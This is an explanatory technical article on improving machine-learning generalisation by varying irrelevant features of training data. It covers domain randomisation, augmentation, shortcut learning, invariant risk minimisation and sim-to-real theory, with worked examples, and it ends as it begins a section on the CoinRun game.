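# Varying irrelevant features of training data to improve generalisation in machine learning

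## What it means to vary the irrelevant parts of training data

Varying the irrelevant features of training data means deliberately changing the parts of the examples that have no bearing on the correct answer, in the hope that the model will work in conditions not covered in training. A roboticist may repaint the walls of a simulated room at random before each practice run. Someone training an image classifier may crop or recolour the photographs, and someone training a language model may reword its instructions. The aim is to prevent a common failure, in which a model trained on narrow data relies on a background, texture or turn of phrase unrelated to its task and goes wrong when that feature changes.

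### A network that recognises forks

*Broadening the training set for alignment* (Herd, 2026) describes a neural network that learned to recognise common objects, built in a laboratory where Herd worked on models of brain function. Suppose such a network must recognise forks, and its training pictures show a few designs of fork from several angles and under several lights. The mixture of conditions behind those pictures, including how often each condition occurs, is the *training distribution*. *Generalisation* is correct performance on pictures that were not among the training examples, and its difficulty depends on where the new pictures come from. If the trainers set some pictures aside at random and test on those, the test matches the training distribution. If the network is used in a kitchen with coloured lamps and odd cutlery, it faces a *distribution shift*. Pictures from that kitchen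 are *out-of-distribution* because they come from conditions that differ from the training data in some way that can be stated.

A *core feature* determines the correct output, or bears on it, in every setting of interest. For forks, the handle and the tines are core features. A *nuisance factor* can change without changing the correct output, as the light, the camera angle and a pattern printed on the metal all can. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, put this into symbols. They treat each example $x$ as the product of a list of attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, one of which is the label that the model must predict. In a mammogram the label might be "cancer" or "benign", and a nuisance attribute might be the hospital that took the picture. The joint distribution then splits in two:

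$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\, p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

The term $p(y^{1:K})$ is how often each combination of attributes occurs, for instance forks on a checked cloth in lamplight. The term $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ describes what a scene with those attributes looks like. Wiles and colleagues assume that a distribution shift changes the first term but not the second. If so, a trainer who can control how often each combination occurs can prepare a model for the shift.

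A nuisance factor does most harm when it is a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the correct output in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the problem by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on such pictures could not have exposed the problem. Once position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than random guessing. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.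 It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that and the hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Relevant and irrelevant dimensions

Herd finds the division into "in" and "out of" distribution too coarse, and pictures the training data as an island. A new fork of familiar design, seen from familiar angles, sits near the shore. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is far out to sea. If a network has trained on forks with three tines and forks with five, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data on most sides. If it has trained on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay, because its material, overall shape, lighting and angle are all familiar but its number of tines, an important feature, is not.

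The trainer can respond by adding forks with two and six tines. This broadens the data along a *relevant* dimension, because the number of tines affects whether the object counts as a fork. Someone has to decide the right label before the new pictures are useful, and Herd remarks that people might be unsure too. Alternatively, the trainer can render patterned surfaces on the objects, which broadens the data along an *irrelevant* dimension. A fork with a flowered handle is still a fork, so the old label carries over and a program can generate thousands of varied copies. Herd wants both kinds of broadening for training AI systems' ethical judgement, but the distinction applies to any task.

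Whether a dimension is irrelevant depends on what the model is for. Viewpoint is a nuisance factor for a network that identifies an object, but it is the target for a network that predicts the object's orientation. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained networks on both tasks, so category and viewpoint were each a nuisance factor in predicting the other. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, give an example from robotics in which a robot arm earns a reward for reaching a red goal. If random recolouring changes the goal's colour, the image no longer matches the reward, and the variation harms the training it was meant to improve.

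### Ways of adding variation

*Domain randomisation* draws nuisance factors or uncertain physical parameters at random for each training example or episode, usually in a simulator. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021) write each observation as $o(x, e)$, where $x$ stands for relevant properties such as an object's pose and $e$ for irrelevant ones such as its texture. Because the program sets both, it can render the same fork under many different lights and textures and label every image correctly.

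*Data augmentation* alters existing examples in ways that the trainer assumes will leave the correct output unchanged. Mozifian and colleagues distinguish it from domain randomisation, which changes the scene before the image is rendered, whereas augmentation changes the image afterwards. Augmentation therefore needs no simulator and works on ordinary photographs, but cropping or flipping a photograph cannot show an object from the other side.

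Collecting data in more places adds variation that nobody had to think of in advance. But the collector gives up control over what varies, because a second hospital may differ from the first in its scanners, patients and rate of disease all at once.

Adding new tasks is different from varying irrelevant features. A network that recognises forks can also learn to count their tines, but the tablecloth in its training images may stay the same. An extra task also does not reliably help with unfamiliar conditions. Madan and colleagues trained networks to name an object and report its viewpoint. Networks that shared layers between the two tasks did marginally better than separate networks on the combinations of object and viewpoint used in training, but substantially worse on new combinations.

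### Variety and quantity

Ten thousand photographs of forks on the same tablecloth have no more variation in tablecloth than ten do. Geirhos and colleagues observe that enlarging a dataset by orders of magnitude does not remove shortcuts, because the systematic biases grow with it. Trainers who add variation usually add examples too, so if the model improves, either change may be the cause. A fair comparison holds the number of examples fixed or, when a simulator can supply unlimited new examples, the computation spent on training.

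The 2020 study by Madan and colleagues followed this rule. They laid out each dataset as a grid, with object categories as rows and viewpoints as columns; one dataset had 15,000 rendered pictures of five car models from five ranges of angle. They reserved one cell in every row and column for testing, then trained networks on a growing share of the remaining cells. The total number of pictures stayed constant, so each cell supplied fewer. Accuracy rose substantially on the reserved combinations but fell somewhat on new pictures of the trained combinations. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) describe the same pattern in human and animal learning in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*. Varied input makes early learning harder and later performance more general, a principle that different fields have repeatedly rediscovered under new names.

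*Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (Madan, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment that varied almost exactly the nuisance factors listed for the fork. The researchers rendered indoor scenes and divided lighting, surface material and viewpoint into five non-overlapping "domains" each, so that 250 materials, for example, became five sets of fifty. They kept one domain for testing and drew a training set of fixed size from one, two, three or four of the others. They repeated this with photographs of toys, using colour correction to imitate new lighting and automatic restyling of the image to imitate new materials. The table gives the accuracy of a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the unseen domain.

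| What changed at test | Rendered rooms, 1 training domain | Rendered rooms, 4 domains | Toy photographs, 1 domain | Toy photographs, 4 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Material | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

These gains came from variety alone, since the number of images did not increase. Their size may not be typical. The fifty unseen materials came from the same collection of 250 as the others, so they were an easier test than materials from outside it would be. The rise from 0.36 to 0.96 was for restyled photographs, not toys made of new materials. Even with four domains, accuracy on unseen viewpoints reached only 0.73 in the rendered rooms and 0.75 on the toys, and Madan and colleagues conclude that greater diversity is not enough to solve the viewpoint problem.

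### Decorrelation, coverage and hidden parameters

Varying the training data can help in two ways. The first is *decorrelation*, which breaks the link between a nuisance factor and the correct output. If a dataset has 500 pictures of forks, all on blue cloth, and 500 of spoons, all on white, a network can tell them apart by the colour of the cloth. Placing half the forks and half the spoons on each cloth adds no new colour, but a network that relies on colour will then be right only half the time. The network may still fail on a green cloth, which it has never seen. The second is *coverage*, which widens the range of values in training until those met in use fall inside or near it, here by adding cloths of many colours. A trainer can achieve either without the other. Using dozens of shades of blue under the forks and dozens of greys under the spoons would widen the range, but the network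 could still tell them apart by colour.

Wiles and colleagues keep the corresponding failures apart. In what they call spurious correlation, an attribute and the label depend on each other in training but not in the test. In unseen data shift, some value $v$ of a nuisance attribute $y^a$ never occurs in training and does occur in the test:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v) > 0.$$

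They add the condition that training must include at least two values of the attribute, since a network trained only on blue examples has no chance to learn that colour can change. *Change is Hard* (2023) makes a similar division and rates generalisation to missing values as harder and more common in real data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Wiles and colleagues' definitions in its tests. The type of failure matters in practice because when Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods, training more than 85,000 models, the best methods differed between datasets and types of shift.

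The two fixed-budget experiments illustrate the difference between decorrelation and coverage. In the 2020 study, every training set included every category and every viewpoint, and lacked only certain pairings of the two. Adding pairings weakened the correlation between category and viewpoint. In the 2022 study, the rendering program assigned materials to objects at random within each domain, so material was a poor shortcut from the start. The rise from 0.64 to 0.89 must therefore come mostly from coverage.

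Engineers also randomise some *hidden parameters*, which are unobserved quantities that, unlike nuisance factors, alter the best action. For example, a robot lifting a fork cannot see how slippery the handle is, but slipperiness changes how hard it should grip. Rabinovitz and colleagues note that some simulators randomise friction and latency (the delay between a command and its effect) as well as textures. Their account of why a network learns to disregard $e$ applies only if the correct output is independent of $e$, which is not true of friction. The robot must either find a grip that works across the whole plausible range of friction or estimate the friction from what happens when it starts to pull. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, mention earlier attempts at both. One team trained a controller to pivot a tool under random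 friction and delays, and it worked on a real robot. Another estimated the physical parameters from the motion as it happened, but had not shown success outside simulation.

### Origins

The idea predates deep learning. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) applied it to robot controllers bred by artificial selection over hundreds or thousands of generations. Real robots were too slow for so many trials, and controllers bred in a simulator tended to exploit its inaccuracies. Jakobi therefore divided the simulator into two parts. The *base set* contains the interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs and that have a real counterpart. The *implementation aspects* are everything else the programmer has to fill in to make a complete virtual world. Jakobi proposed varying the implementation aspects randomly from trial to trial,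 enough that controllers can succeed only by ignoring them. He proposed varying the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model, but warned that with too much variation no reliable controller evolves.

Irrelevant features have to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, reported by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, some simulations contained more noise than the real robot would meet, and the noise was present in every trial. This made it another dependable feature of the simulator, and controllers evolved to use it. In Jakobi's words, they "failed miserably" on the robot.

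To test the hypothesis, Jakobi used a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, which had to drive up a corridor, detect which side a light was on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. His simulator had about 300 lines of code and contained no T-junction. It joined two straight corridors together and returned arbitrary sensor readings wherever the real junction would have looked different. Among other changes, each trial drew a new corridor width between 13 and 23 cm and skewed the wheel speeds by up to 1 cm per second. One evolved network then controlled the real robot for sixty runs and succeeded in all of them, including twenty in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator. This success rate is impressive for such a crude simulation, but Jakobi did not test a controller evolved without the variation for comparison.

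Deep learning researchers took up the practice nearly twenty years later. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone's collision avoidance in virtual hallways with random furniture and textures, and Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on randomly coloured scenes. The reasoning had shifted a little, from decorrelation to coverage. Jakobi held that controllers do not need to encounter every possible case as long as the unreliable aspects become useless to them, whereas Tobin and colleagues hoped that enough variability would make the real world look like "just another variation".

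Researchers have since tested the idea in settings that differ in what they can establish. In an artificial world, the experimenter controls every factor and can identify the cause of an improvement, but also makes up the shift that the model is tested on. Robot trials test transfer from a simulator to the real world, usually with few runs and many differences acting at once. Altered photographs start from real images, but each alteration is a guess about what will change. Data from many hospitals or countries contain shifts that actually happened, but the factors involved are hard to separate. For language models, it is hard even to list the dimensions of variation. When a reader asked Herd which ones were relevant, he replied that he did not know and did not think anyone else did.

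## Why irrelevant variation should help in theory, and when it cannot

Randomising a nuisance feature should discourage a model from relying on it. A model that relies on the feature makes errors whenever the feature is misleading, and these errors raise its average training loss. This argument depends on several conditions, some of which often fail in practice.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. In domain randomisation the average runs over nuisance factors as well as over the task. As before, $o(x,e)$ is a picture with task factor $x$, such as an object's shape, and nuisance factor $e$, such as the lamp above it. If $y$ is the correct output and $f$ the model, then in the notation of Rabinovitz and colleagues training minimises

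$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DR}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\big[\,\ell\big(f(o(x,e)),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws.

Suppose the program draws $x$ and $e$ independently, and $y$ depends only on $x$. If a model's average loss is 0.30 under one lamp, 0.20 under another and 0.25 under a third, and the lamps are equally common, its overall loss is 0.25. A second model that gives each object the output the first would give under the 0.20 lamp has a loss of 0.20 under every lamp. The same can be done with any starting model, so using the lamp can never lower the best achievable loss. Rabinovitz and colleagues proved a version of this for networks that process $x$ and $e$ through separate features, showing that some optimal setting of the weights gives $e$ a weight of zero.

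Their proof allows for other optimal settings that still use the lamp, but with squared error there are none. If the correct output is 1 and a model predicts 0.8 under one lamp and 1.2 under another, its squared error is 0.04 each time, but the average of its two predictions has no error. Any model whose output changes with the lamp therefore does worse than a model that outputs the average. If the loss only counts mistakes, the two models can tie, so an optimal model may still use the lamp wherever this adds no mistakes.

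Two further conditions apply. First, the picture must contain enough information to identify the task factor. A white fork under a yellow lamp can produce the same pixels as a yellow fork under a white one. Second, the average covers only the lamps that the program draws, so two models with equal training loss may behave quite differently under a green lamp that was absent from training.

Randomising a nuisance factor can even teach a network to encode it, if the target also contains that factor. Rabinovitz and colleagues describe this problem in contrastive learning, which needs no human labels. A network receives one frame of a video and must pick a later frame of the same video from a batch of decoys. If each video has its own random texture, the texture identifies the right frame, so training rewards the network for encoding it. They fix this by rendering the later frame again with a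 new texture, which makes the target independent of $e$.

### When a shortcut stops paying

A small calculation shows how much randomisation it takes to remove a shortcut. Suppose two labels are equally common and a classifier sees two features. The core feature matches the label 90% of the time, both in training and in use. The surface feature matches it 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use. Given the label, the two features are independent.

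The classifier has to choose between the features only when they disagree. In training, the surface feature is right and the core feature wrong in $0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$ of examples, and the reverse holds in $0.90 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$. The best classifier on the training set therefore always follows the surface feature, which gives it 95% accuracy in training and 50% in use.

Now let the trainer randomise the surface feature in a share $r$ of the examples. The feature then matches the label with frequency

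$$0.95(1-r) + 0.50\,r = 0.95 - 0.45\,r.$$

This falls below 0.90 once $r$ exceeds $0.05/0.45$, or about 11%. Beyond that point the best classifier follows the core feature.

| Share of examples randomised | Surface feature matches label in training | Best classifier follows | Accuracy where the shortcut still holds | Accuracy where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | surface | 95% | 50% |
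| 5% | 92.75% | surface | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 86% | core | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | core | 90% | 90% |

The change is abrupt. Randomising 5% of the examples has no effect, and going from 20% to 100% changes no decisions. Researchers have looked for a similarly abrupt change in trained agents using CoinRun, a video game in which the position of a coin serves as the shortcut.

Randomisation lowers the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 90% where the shortcut still holds. If the shortcut holds in a share $q$ of the cases met in use, a classifier that follows it has an accuracy of $0.50 + 0.45q$, which exceeds 0.90 only when $q$ is above about 89%. A hospital that will only use a model on its own scanner might reasonably keep the shortcut.

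The 11% threshold, however, applies to the classifier's decisions and not to its confidence. At $r = 20\%$, a classifier that reports probabilities will assign 98% probability to its answer when the two features agree, but in use it will then be right only 90% of the time. Additional shortcuts also raise the threshold. With two surface features of this kind, independent of each other given the label and each randomised in 20% of examples, the classifier goes against the core feature whenever both surface features oppose it, and is right only 70% of the time in use. To make it follow the core feature in every case, the trainer must randomise each surface feature in more than 44% of examples. With ten surface features, the figure is about 88%. Real images contain many weak surface cues, so randomising one of them to just past its own threshold gives the trainer little assurance that the classifier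 will follow the core feature.

### Averaging over transformations

Data augmentation has a different justification when no shortcut is involved, as when someone adds mirror images to a set of photographs and tests on ordinary photographs. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, treat the alterations as a mathematical *group*, a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo, such as all rotations of an image. They assume that a transformed example $gX$ is exactly as likely as the original $X$, so that a bird is as probable upside down as upright. Training with random transformations then minimises the average loss over all transformed copies of the data:

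$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[L(\theta, gX_i)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of original examples, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over the transformations the trainer draws.

The benefit comes from a reduction in variance. Suppose that a procedure estimates some quantity as 4 from one dataset and as 6 from the mirror image of that dataset. By assumption the two datasets were equally likely, so the difference between 4 and 6 is an accident of sampling. Averaging gives 5 in either case and removes the accident. For any quantity $f(X)$ with average $\bar{f}(X)$ over the transformed copies, Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that

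$$\operatorname{Cov} f(X) = \operatorname{Cov} \bar{f}(X) + \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{g} f(gX).$$

The last term is the scatter among transformed copies of the same data, and averaging over them removes it without adding bias. In a small experiment with 15 repetitions, the researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with and without random flips and crops. Augmentation raised test accuracy, and the gain was larger when they halved the training data. This fits the theory, since chance differences between samples matter most when the samples are small.

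The theorem assumes that the transformations leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so it does not cover distribution shift. It explains why flips help on ordinary test photographs, but not why a robot benefits from training with pink walls that no real building has. When the invariance is only approximate, Chen, Dobriban and Lee find that averaging still lowers variance but introduces bias. The bias depends on the distance between the original and transformed data, and augmentation does harm if the bias outweighs the reduction in variance.

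In linear regression, extra examples can raise the error on ordinary test data even if every added label is exactly right and a perfect linear model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

A small example shows how this can happen. The correct output equals the first of three features, so the other two are nuisance factors. The only training example is $(1, 1, 0)$, with output 1. Many weightings fit it, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The trainer then adds a copy with both nuisance factors raised by one, $(1, 2, 1)$, and correctly keeps the output at 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$.

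The model now relies less on the second feature, but it has started to use the third. Its weights on these two irrelevant features cancel out only along the direction of the augmentation. If the features in ordinary use are independent, with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 16, the mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 2.

Varying the two nuisance factors separately or adding a few more ordinary examples would have forced both weights to zero. The danger is therefore greatest when data are scarce, which is also when people most want to augment. The variance theorem does not apply here because shifting two features by a fixed amount changes the distribution of the inputs.

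### Variation as a causal intervention

Several researchers have used causal theory to explain gains under distribution shift. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give the example of photographs of cows and camels. The country where someone takes a photograph influences both the animal and the landscape, so cows tend to appear on pasture and camels on sand, even though the landscape does not determine the animal. An experimenter could break this link by *intervening*, that is, by physically moving a cow into a desert. Doing this thousands of times is impractical, so Ilse and colleagues ask when altering the photograph can substitute for moving the animal.

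They write the photograph as $x = f_X(h_d, h_y)$, where $h_d$ stands for features that come from the landscape, such as colour, and $h_y$ for features that come from the animal, such as shape. The alteration must satisfy

$$\operatorname{aug}\big(f_X(h_d, h_y)\big) = f_X\big(\operatorname{do}(h_d),\, h_y\big),$$

where "do" marks an intervention. In words, altering the photograph must give the same result as changing the landscape first and then taking the photograph. If a random shift of colour meets this condition, the altered photographs resemble what the impractical experiment would have produced, and colour no longer predicts the animal.

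The condition fails if the alteration misses some landscape features or damages features of the animal. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say there is usually no way to check for them in practice. They argue that augmentation may still help if it weakens the false link more than it damages the true signal. To choose an alteration, they train a classifier to predict which domain a picture came from and keep the alteration that makes this prediction hardest. This favours alterations that remove landscape features, but a filter that blanked out the whole picture would score best, so someone still has to choose sensible candidates.

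Mozifian and colleagues conclude that, for robots, the variation need not be realistic. A wall texture that exists nowhere is useful if wall texture differs between the simulator and the world. However, their guarantee that a learner can identify the causes of its reward requires an intervention on every variable and assumes linear relationships with Gaussian noise. They also argue that any change that leaves rewards and dynamics equivalent will improve generalisation. The regression example gives reason to doubt this when data are limited, because the change in that example also left the correct output unchanged.

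Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, obtained a stronger result for learning without labels. They suppose that hidden variables generate each picture and that these fall into two blocks. Augmentation never changes the *content* $c$ but may change the *style* $s$. A network $g$ turns each picture into a short list of numbers, its code, and training minimises

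$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\big\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered version of $x$. The squared distance penalises different codes for two versions of the same picture. The entropy $H$ rewards codes that are spread out, which stops the network from giving every picture the same code. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that any smooth network reaching the minimum encodes all of the content and nothing else. If the code depended on style, there would be a whole region of pictures whose two versions received different codes.

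The proof assumes unlimited data, a known number of content variables, and pictures from which every hidden variable is in principle recoverable. Each style variable must also have some chance of changing, and the changes must fill out a region. The regression example would not meet this last condition, because its two nuisance factors moved only along a line.

Content is thus whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not it matters for the task. In one experiment, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under coloured lights and against coloured backgrounds. They trained networks on pairs of altered pictures, then tested what they could predict from the networks' codes. In the table, the class column gives the score of a linear classifier, and the hue column gives the share of variation in background hue that a regression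 explained.

| How the two versions of a picture differed | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Scene rendered again with new positions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Scene rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The row for small crops shows what happens when nobody varies a factor. Background hue survived every crop, so it could easily be used to match two versions of a picture. The network encoded hue perfectly and discarded the object, whose class score of 0.14 is what random guessing among seven classes would give. Adding colour distortion removed this easy solution and raised the class score to 1.00. Colour distortion alone gave a class score of only 0.42, whereas the class remained fully readable when the researchers changed the hues inside the scene and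 rendered it again. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be hard to design image alterations that leave chosen factors intact. This favours simulators, where a program can change one factor directly.

The opposite mistake is to vary a feature that matters, like the colour of the robot arm's red goal. Randomising a core feature while keeping the label fixed teaches the model to ignore that feature. Randomising the two-feature classifier's core feature in every training example would have kept any method from scoring above 50% in use.

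### How many environments it takes

A trainer who cannot intervene may instead collect data from several environments, hoping that a shortcut will hold in some and fail in others. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments this requires for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The reasoning is that a shortcut's strength varies between environments, so a classifier based on it cannot be optimal in all of them.

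In their model a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ generates two sets of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same link $\mu_c$ with the label in every environment, while the link $\mu_e$ of the environmental features $z_e$ changes between environments. Suppose there are $E$ training environments and $d_e$ environmental features, and the input is a linear function of all the features. IRM then finds the right predictor when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features achieves a lower training loss than the right one.

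Shortcuts can combine into a feature that looks stable across the training data. Suppose that sick patients' scans at hospital A are brighter than healthy patients' by 3 units and score 1 unit higher on some marker in the image. At hospital B the differences are 1 and 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum differs by 4 units at both hospitals, so it looks like a dependable sign of illness. At a new hospital where both differences are $-2$, sick patients would have the lower sum. With a third training hospital where the differences are 3 and 3, the sum is no longer stable, and no weighting of the two features except zero gives the same difference at all three training hospitals. Two environmental features therefore need three hospitals. A medical image may have thousands of such features, and few studies include that many hospitals.

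The outlook is worse without the linear assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor exists that comes very close to satisfying the IRM objective and almost matches the right predictor on the training environments, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in sufficiently different environments. Its accuracy is close to zero where the shortcuts reverse. Only training environments that roughly cover the possible ones prevent this, and the invariance penalty was supposed to make such coverage unnecessary.

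These theorems assume unlimited data from each environment and concern IRM and related objectives, so they do not set a limit on domain randomisation. A program that assigns textures independently of the label removes any link between the two, whereas a new hospital only changes how irrelevant features are linked to the label. The trainer therefore does not need to count environments for the factors that the program randomises, but the simulator is still a single environment for every factor that the program does not randomise.

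### Hidden parameters and memory

Friction, mass and delay need a separate theory because they change the best action. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds, each with its own physical parameters. Training draws a world at random for each episode and finds the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average reward. The paper assumes that the real world is one of the $M$, though nobody knows which, and bounds the *gap*, the reward that the policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy for that world.

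A policy with a high average across the $M$ worlds could still fail in the real one. Chen, Hu and colleagues bound how large that failure can be. If some policy loses at most $C$ in each world, its losses total at most $MC$. The randomised policy has the best average, so its losses also total at most $MC$. Since no loss is negative, its loss in the real world alone is at most $MC$.

The remaining task is to find a policy with a small $C$, and memory can help. For example, a robot might have two buttons, one of which moves it forward and earns a point. Hidden wiring determines which button works for the whole episode. A policy without memory must press the left button with some fixed probability, so over 1,000 steps it loses at least 500 points under one of the two wirings. A policy that remembers whether its first press worked loses at most one point. Robot engineers often use networks with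 memory for this purpose. Memory gives no such advantage for a true nuisance factor, such as wall colour, because knowing it would not change the best action.

For an episode of $H$ steps, the general bound is

$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

The *diameter* $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other by the best route. The gap grows roughly as the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of $H$. Chen, Hu and colleagues also prove that without such differences, no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{DMH}$.

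In practice these bounds are loose. With 100 worlds and a diameter of 10, the general bound falls below the total possible reward only after about 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The diameter assumption also excludes irreversible mistakes, so it allows a robot to push a cup out of place if it can push it back, but not to drop a glass and break it. Without the assumption, the gap can be as large as a constant fraction of the total possible reward.

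For continuous parameters such as friction, Chen, Hu and colleagues divide the main term of the bound by the probability of drawing a simulated world close to the real one. Making the range of friction ten times wider, with nothing else changed, therefore makes this term ten times larger. The theorem applies only if the range includes the real world's friction, but making the range wider than necessary weakens the guarantee.

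Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, derive a suitable width for one standard problem. A linear system moves according to

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + B U_t + W_t,$$

where $X_t$ is its state, $U_t$ the control input and $W_t$ random noise. The controller has to keep both state and input small, and its designer has to estimate $A$ and $B$ from $N$ experiments. One option is to treat the estimate as the truth, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*. Another is *robust control*, which prepares for the worst system that is consistent with the data. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a range of plausible systems.

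Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which certainty equivalence fails. Without control, the state of a one-dimensional system grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, but the designer estimates 1.01. The controller that is optimal for 1.01 reduces the growth factor by about 0.042, to about 1.008, so the state still grows without limit. Randomisation instead minimises the average cost over a range of plausible systems. If that range includes growth factors around 1.05, a controller that fails to stabilise those systems has an infinite average cost, so randomisation would not select it.

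The researchers recommend drawing systems uniformly from the statistical confidence region around the estimate. They prove that the excess cost then falls in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(H\, F^{-1}\right),$$

where $H$ now measures how sensitive the cost is to estimation errors and $F$ measures how much an experiment reveals about the parameters. No method can improve on this rate except by a constant factor. Certainty equivalence achieves it as well, while the best known bound for robust control is larger. The confidence region matters because it shrinks as data accumulate. Their bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the randomisation, and if the range stayed fixed, this term would remain however many experiments the designer ran.

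Randomisation is attractive in practice because it performs well with few data. In 500 simulated runs on a three-dimensional system, it stabilised the system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence and later improved faster than robust control. However, Fujinami and colleagues could not prove the early advantage, and their proof requires more experiments for randomisation than for certainty equivalence.

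They also assume, as Chen, Hu and colleagues do, that the true system belongs to the family under study. This assumption fails when a rigid-body simulator is used to model a soft rubber gripper, because no setting of friction or mass makes a rigid body soft. Practitioners often credit randomisation with tolerating such errors, but Fujinami and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Assumptions that real data break

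Real data rarely divide neatly into relevant and irrelevant features. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The type of scanner isn't part of the disease, but it helps predict how ill a patient is for as long as the hospital keeps this practice. A model that ignores the scanner type loses that information, while a model that uses it may fail when the hospital buys portable scanners for everyone. We can calculate how each choice affects accuracy, as with the 90% and 95% of the two-feature classifier, but someone has to predict which practices will last.

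Von Kügelgen and colleagues and Rosenfeld and colleagues both assume that all the hidden variables behind a picture can be recovered from it, which isn't true of photographs. For example, if a hand covers the tines of a fork, the surroundings, such as a cutlery drawer, may be the best remaining evidence of what the object is. Randomising the surroundings removes this evidence along with the shortcuts.

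Most of the theorems also describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Chen, Hu and colleagues, for example, assume a procedure that returns the optimal policy. In the two-feature example, the best classifier stops using the surface feature at 11% randomisation, but a real network that learns colour long before shape may need far more, and we can't work out how much from theory alone.

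## Controlled experiments in games, rendered scenes and invented text

The cleanest experiments on irrelevant variation use synthetic data. Because a program generates each game level or sentence from a known set of features, researchers can vary one feature, hold the rest fixed and measure how much variation a model needs to generalise.

### How many game levels are enough

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun to measure generalisation. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The players were neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which they learn by trial and error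 with reward as the only guide.

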